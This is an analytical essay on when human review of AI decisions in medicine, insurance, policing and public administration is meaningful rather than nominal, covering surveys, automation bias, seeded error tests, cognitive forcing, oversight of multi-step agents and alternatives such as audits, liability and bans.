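The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* questioned 1,692 doctors in January and early February 2026. More than 80 percent used AI at work, twice the share in 2023. They used it mostly to write notes and summarize documents or research, so many of them have more experience correcting an AI's prose than overruling its decisions. Eighty-eight percent of the doctors surveyed were at least mildly concerned about losing skills, and those with less than 10 years in practice worried more. In a survey described in Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 74 percent of clinicians expected the loss of skills to be among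 the greatest risks of relying on AI too much.

In Gallup's poll, 89 percent of providers had used AI in the past year, but only 20 percent had received formal training on it. Most of the laws that set qualifications for reviewers require a medical license, which does not show that the holder has had such training. Without it, it is harder to assume that a licensed reviewer knows where a model tends to fail. Training alone would not solve the problem, though, since the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan still followed wrong advice.

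*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* combines interviews with a survey of acute care staff. Judging by the margins of error, only about 60 people answered the survey. Seventy-nine percent agreed that understanding how an AI reaches its output would increase their trust in it, but only 47 percent agreed that AI gives reliable and accurate insights. In the interviews, a nurse practitioner insisted on being able to override a tool, and a nurse said, "I only trust AI 50%." In German focus groups described in *Physicians’ attitudes and acceptance towards artificial intelligence in medical care*, one participant said that using AI had to be voluntary.

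These answers show what clinicians want but are weak evidence of how they behave. Someone can sincerely promise to verify an AI's output and still accept its mistakes. When researchers gave radiologists wrong suggestions, even very experienced ones often accepted them.

The surveys also concentrate on clinicians who treat patients. An insurer's medical director, a police examiner or a content moderator may face stricter quotas and have less freedom to disagree. An anonymous survey of these reviewers could ask how long they spent on their last case, whether they opened the file, and what happened the last time they overruled the software. Reviewers may fear for their jobs or misjudge their own habits, so their answers would be imperfect, but they could describe working conditions that patients and regulators cannot see.

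### What public preference can justify

Surveys are good evidence of whether people will accept a service, and acceptance can affect results. Bracic and colleagues warn that patients who distrust AI may avoid new AI-based care, or stop using existing services once AI becomes part of them. A less accurate procedure can therefore sometimes do more good because people trust it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that removing the radiologist from a screening program raised the share of cancers detected by 5 percent but led 10 percent of women to stay away. If those women had the same cancer risk as the rest, the program would find about 5 percent fewer cancers overall.

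This argument is weaker where people have no choice. A suspect cannot decline an arrest, and a patient usually cannot change insurers in the middle of treatment. But public bodies also need people to accept their authority. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" for government agencies, and that they should also give reasons, let people participate and provide review suited to automated systems. Witnesses might be less willing to help a police force if they believed software alone decided whom to arrest.

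Surveys cannot show whether human review catches mistakes. *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (DHInsights, 2025) describes a study in which 300 people rated medical advice without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written it. They found the AI's advice more trustworthy, even when it was wrong. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, letting people adjust an algorithm's predictions made them more willing to use it but made their final decisions less accurate.

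The public's preference for human review may even encourage companies to provide it in name only. An insurer that wants customers to accept its software could spend years making it more accurate, or it could pay a doctor to sign the denials and advertise that a doctor makes every decision. The second option is cheaper, and it may win as much trust if customers cannot tell careful review from a signature. Customers, as well as officials, would then be relying on the false assurance that Green warns about.

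Supporters of a firm requirement can reply that trust is a reason for the rule regardless of how review affects accuracy, but this holds only if people get the kind of review they believe they are getting. Patients who trust Cigna because a doctor signs their denial letters would probably feel deceived to learn that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Such trust can disappear as soon as a journalist obtains the records, and until then it may discourage people from appealing.

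Patients also often lack the information to judge. Seventy-two percent of the adults in the Pew Research Center's survey said it was extremely or very important that providers tell them when using AI in their care. Yet nearly half were not sure whether anyone had already done so, and 53 percent felt they had little or no say in the matter, Healthcare Dive reports. Telling patients that a clinician reviewed a decision would address only part of this concern, because they would also need to know what the clinician looked at and how often clinicians in that job change the result.

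## What makes human review real or nominal

A clinician can sign a denial letter without reading the patient's file, so regulators need other evidence of whether the file was read. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's involvement improves the system's decisions and is more than a formality. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions from earlier research: a reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the power to override, and intentions that fit the role.

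*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. To monitor a system, reviewers must have the right information, notice what matters in it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act, and there must still be something useful they can do.

### Six conditions

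Reviewers need enough time to look for evidence that the AI is wrong. People under time pressure search less and rely more on the software. How much time reviewers need depends on the question. The EDPS says that checking whether a photo shows someone driving is quick, while judging whether it shows a traffic offense takes longer. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim was too short for either.

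Reviewers also need evidence beyond the AI's output. If the software misreads a chart and the reviewer sees only the software's summary, nothing in it will look wrong. The reviewer needs the original record, or a source the software never used, such as the treating doctor. Physicians in Utah's pilot had only the information the AI had gathered.

A competent reviewer must know both the subject and the software's typical mistakes. The EDPS recommends training reviewers on examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which such training reduced automation bias. Employers should also test reviewers' ability, because experience doesn't guarantee it. Passport officers who checked faces every day did no better at the task than untrained people.

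The formal power to override an algorithm means little if using it gets the reviewer into trouble. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but EDPS reports that they had too much work and no clear guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Extra work can also discourage overrides, as in Nevada's plan for benefits referees.

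Reviewers who are free to disagree may still have no reason to. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records, and employees were supposed to check the resulting debt notices. Performance targets rewarded employees for issuing more notices, and many processed them without proper review. The companies in Medicare's WISeR pilot have a similar incentive because they are paid only for refusals.

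The last condition is independence from earlier judgments. In a sequential check, a second person reviews the first person's decision and may be swayed by it. A parallel check avoids this by having two people judge the case without knowing each other's answer. Evidence can lose its independence even if nobody reveals the earlier answer. For example, a face search may put a lookalike in a photo lineup, and a witness may then pick that person because of the same resemblance.

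Failing to meet one condition can undo much of the benefit of meeting the others. Suppose reviewers open the file in 80 percent of the cases the AI got wrong, notice the error in 60 percent of those, and are willing to override the AI in 70 percent of the cases where they notice it. They would correct only about a third of the AI's errors.

### Why a high agreement rate proves nothing

Critics often cite how rarely reviewers disagree with the software. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of RisCanvi, which rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although just 18 percent of the prisoners it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement may mean that the review was nominal, but the officials may also have had good reason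 to keep most of the ratings, because a group in which 18 percent reoffend can still be riskier than the rest.

Careful reviewers of an accurate system will also agree with it nearly all the time. The table compares three imaginary reviewers who each check 10,000 decisions, of which the AI got 2 percent (200) wrong.

| Reviewer | Overrides | AI errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Caught in a test with 200 seeded errors |
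|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half the errors and makes none | 100 | 100 | 0 | About 100 |
| Overrides 1% of cases at random | 100 | 2 | 98 | About 2 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two reviewers have the same override rate, but one halves the number of errors and the other increases it. The careful reviewer agrees with the AI 99 percent of the time, only one percentage point less often than the reviewer who accepts everything. In a sample of 100 decisions, the careful reviewer has a 37 percent chance of overriding none.

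Green notes that some European and British guidance treats decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. A minimum override rate would be a bad way to enforce such guidance. If the AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases and reviewers have to override 5 percent, even a reviewer who catches every error must overturn three correct decisions for every 100 reviewed.

Seeded test cases, which are known wrong outputs that an employer slips into the queue, are a better measure. Two hundred are enough to tell the three reviewers apart, because chance would rarely move the careful reviewer's score outside 86 to 114. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds fictional threats to X-ray images of bags and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS says this keeps screeners alert as well as measuring their performance.

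The test cases have to resemble real mistakes. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in research papers. The first errors were basic and too easy for the AI models to find, so the researchers had to delete information from the papers to make better ones. Tests for medical reviewers also need cases with missing information, because most of the severe errors in language models' medical advice were omissions.

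*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting known errors in the review queue but warns that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance. The queue also needs correct outputs that look wrong, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override the AI. The employer must remove every test case before it takes effect, or a patient could receive a denial that was only a test. Reviewers may learn to spot the tests without getting better at finding real errors.

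### Evidence on remedies

Reviewers who have to answer before they see the AI's output cannot simply copy it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea with 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Most of them received suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, ask for the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Researchers call the last three designs cognitive forcing because they interrupt automatic acceptance.

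| What participants saw | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | Does not apply | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of AI errors that people caught, though people without AI still did much better on the cases the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also led people to reject some good advice.

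Later tests had mixed results. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people to judge a defendant's guilt from witness statements that contradicted the AI's assessment. Of those who judged before seeing the AI's answer, 66 percent were right, compared with 37 percent of those who had already seen it. But after the first group saw the AI's wrong answer and could revise their own, only 43 percent were right. Few of them adopted the AI's answer, and most of those who ended up wrong had chosen a "medium" probability of guilt. When the AI was right, people who saw its answer first did better.

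In the trial by Everett and colleagues, *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors also did better on the final diagnosis and next steps if they saw the AI's analysis first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment in which three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) still lists cognitive forcing among the methods that help.

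Forcing may work best for people who trust the AI too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that making people pause over the AI's advice when their trust was high improved their decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective designs frustrating and can perform worse if interrupted too much. But having reviewers answer before they see the AI's advice also leaves a record of their own view, so an auditor can see how often the AI changed it and whether the change was for the better.

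AI explanations help mainly when they make the answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that partial explanations, intended to make people think harder, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full ones worked better. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar, where a full explanation is probably easy to verify.

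An insurer's software could similarly cite the chart page and coverage rule behind a denial. But a simple explanation that the reviewer cannot check may do harm. EDPS describes a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations made the clinicians less accurate.

Hiding the first opinion from a second reader is safer than hiding only whether it came from an AI system or a person. *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* shows that hiding the source is feasible. Senior radiologists received draft diagnoses written by either an AI system or a junior colleague. They correctly identified the source in only 27 percent of 1,519 cases and were unsure in almost half. But hiding the source may do little to prevent bias, since volunteers matching faces followed a label equally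 whether it came from a computer or a person.

Two independent readers also cost about twice as much as one and don't always make better decisions. Suppose each reader catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5 percent of its correct outputs. If their mistakes are unrelated and either can override the AI, together they catch 75 percent of the errors but wrongly override almost 10 percent of the correct outputs. Review by both readers then reduces total errors only if the AI is wrong in more than 11.5 percent of cases, compared with 9.1 percent for a single reader. Sending disagreements to a third person would avoid some of the wrong overrides.

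There is less evidence on workload caps. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts for long-running work, but give no trial results for a limit on cases per reviewer. A cap should help where reviewers are rushing, but not where they would do the task badly even with unlimited time. It also creates a backlog unless the employer hires more people. A law that sets a cap therefore has to specify what happens to cases that nobody reviews in time, for example that a patient's coverage continues.

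Some agencies require written reasons only when a reviewer disagrees with the software, which makes agreeing easier. Requiring reasons for agreement too would remove that difference. Green lists written justifications for overrides among practices that researchers still need to evaluate, and the case for requiring reasons both ways rests mostly on this argument about effort. The main drawbacks are time and boilerplate. If a reviewer agrees with the AI in 99 of 100 cases and spends a minute explaining each agreement, the explanations take 99 minutes. An employer could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of agreements and tell reviewers which cases were selected only after they decide.

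### AI agents that act in many steps

AI agents carry out a task in many steps, often faster than a person can follow. An insurer's agent might request a patient's records, extract the diagnosis, look up the coverage rule and draft a denial. A clinician who reads only the draft may not notice that the agent missed a page of the records. If a case takes 50 steps and each is right 99 percent of the time, about 40 percent of cases will contain at least one mistake. Spending 30 seconds checking each step would take 25 minutes per case.

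Asking a person to approve each step is not a good solution. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who get repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68 percent of which ran for at most 10 steps before someone intervened. It also describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

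Mitchell and colleagues suggest limiting what an AI agent may do without approval, grouping related actions for review, and requiring a check before consequential ones. A law could therefore require review before a denial, an arrest or an account closure, and let the reviewer see the agent's earlier steps. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents interact.

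Other AI systems can monitor an agent's steps and alert a person to suspicious ones, but they can miss problems too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in agents' work to measure how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. AI companies have not published any such test of the people who receive the monitors' alerts.

People can also review agents' work afterward, but it may be hard to keep them motivated. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback made any difference. Filters and a way to share conversations with colleagues helped, but the uncertainty remained. The study is small, but it suggests that employers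 should tell reviewers what happened after they intervened.

### Alternatives to a universal rule

A legislature has options between requiring human review of every decision and requiring none. Each addresses some of the objections to a universal rule but gives up some protection or benefit.

| Alternative | Objection it meets | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Review of adverse decisions only | Delay and cost | Protection from wrongful approvals |
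| Review on appeal | Delay and cost | Help for people who do not appeal, and prevention of early harm |
| Sampling audits | Cost and false assurance | Correction of cases outside the sample |
| Proof before deployment | Inaccurate review and false assurance | Quick adoption of useful systems |
| Liability | Blame falling on the reviewer | Prevention, and help for people who cannot prove a mistake |
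| Bans on some uses | False assurance about unacceptable uses | The benefits of those uses |

Reviewing only adverse decisions suits insurance better than prescription renewals, where a wrong approval can injure the patient. Lawmakers also have to define "adverse" broadly. Otherwise an insurer could let software approve half the therapy sessions a doctor requested, or keep asking for more documents, without technically denying anything.

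Review on appeal directs reviewers to disputed cases and lets the affected person supply facts the software lacked. Few people appeal, though, and the review comes too late for someone who has already been arrested.

Sampling audits cover cases that nobody contests, but EDPS objects that they usually find mistakes only after the harm is done and leave people outside the sample without a remedy. It recommends sampling risky and uncertain cases more heavily and ensuring that the sample covers different groups. Otherwise, auditors can miss errors that affect a small group. Suppose software makes 2,000 decisions about speakers of a minority language and gets 5 percent of them wrong. If auditors check 1 percent of the decisions, they see 20 cases and have a 36 percent chance of finding no errors.

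Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, would require proof before a government agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using one. Some uses would be banned however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People would decide alone when a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. Green would rely mostly on the algorithm when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse.

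If people will work with the software, the agency must also show that reviewers can do their job and that the algorithm improves decisions. Green suggests running experiments first with ordinary people, because these are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would keep monitoring the system after adoption, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan beforehand. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology after a public meeting.

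This proposal addresses the accuracy objection better than a rule that depends on reviewers being competent. It also makes agency leaders responsible for choosing the system. But Green would keep human decision-making as the default until an agency has the required evidence, which is harmful if the existing human decisions are poor. Laboratory results may not hold in a busy office, and a vendor may update its model soon after the tests. Green designed the process for government, so a legislature would have to adapt it for private insurers and platforms, perhaps by having a regulator approve their tests.

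Liability gives the organization a reason to improve both the software and the review, but the incentive is weak if few people sue. Suppose that only 5 percent of people wrongly denied a payment sue, and all of them win. Wrongful denials would stay profitable unless the insurer had to pay each winner at least 20 times what it saved on a denial. Suspects who never learn about a face search cannot sue over it.

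Bans are the strongest answer when people object to any use of a technology. Green argues that facial recognition and predictive policing would remain unjust even with perfect accuracy, and that better human review would make them harder to oppose. But a complete ban on police face searches would deprive detectives of leads in murder and rape cases that they might not get any other way. A narrower ban, like Detroit's rule on lineups that follow a face search, lets detectives keep using the search to find a name.
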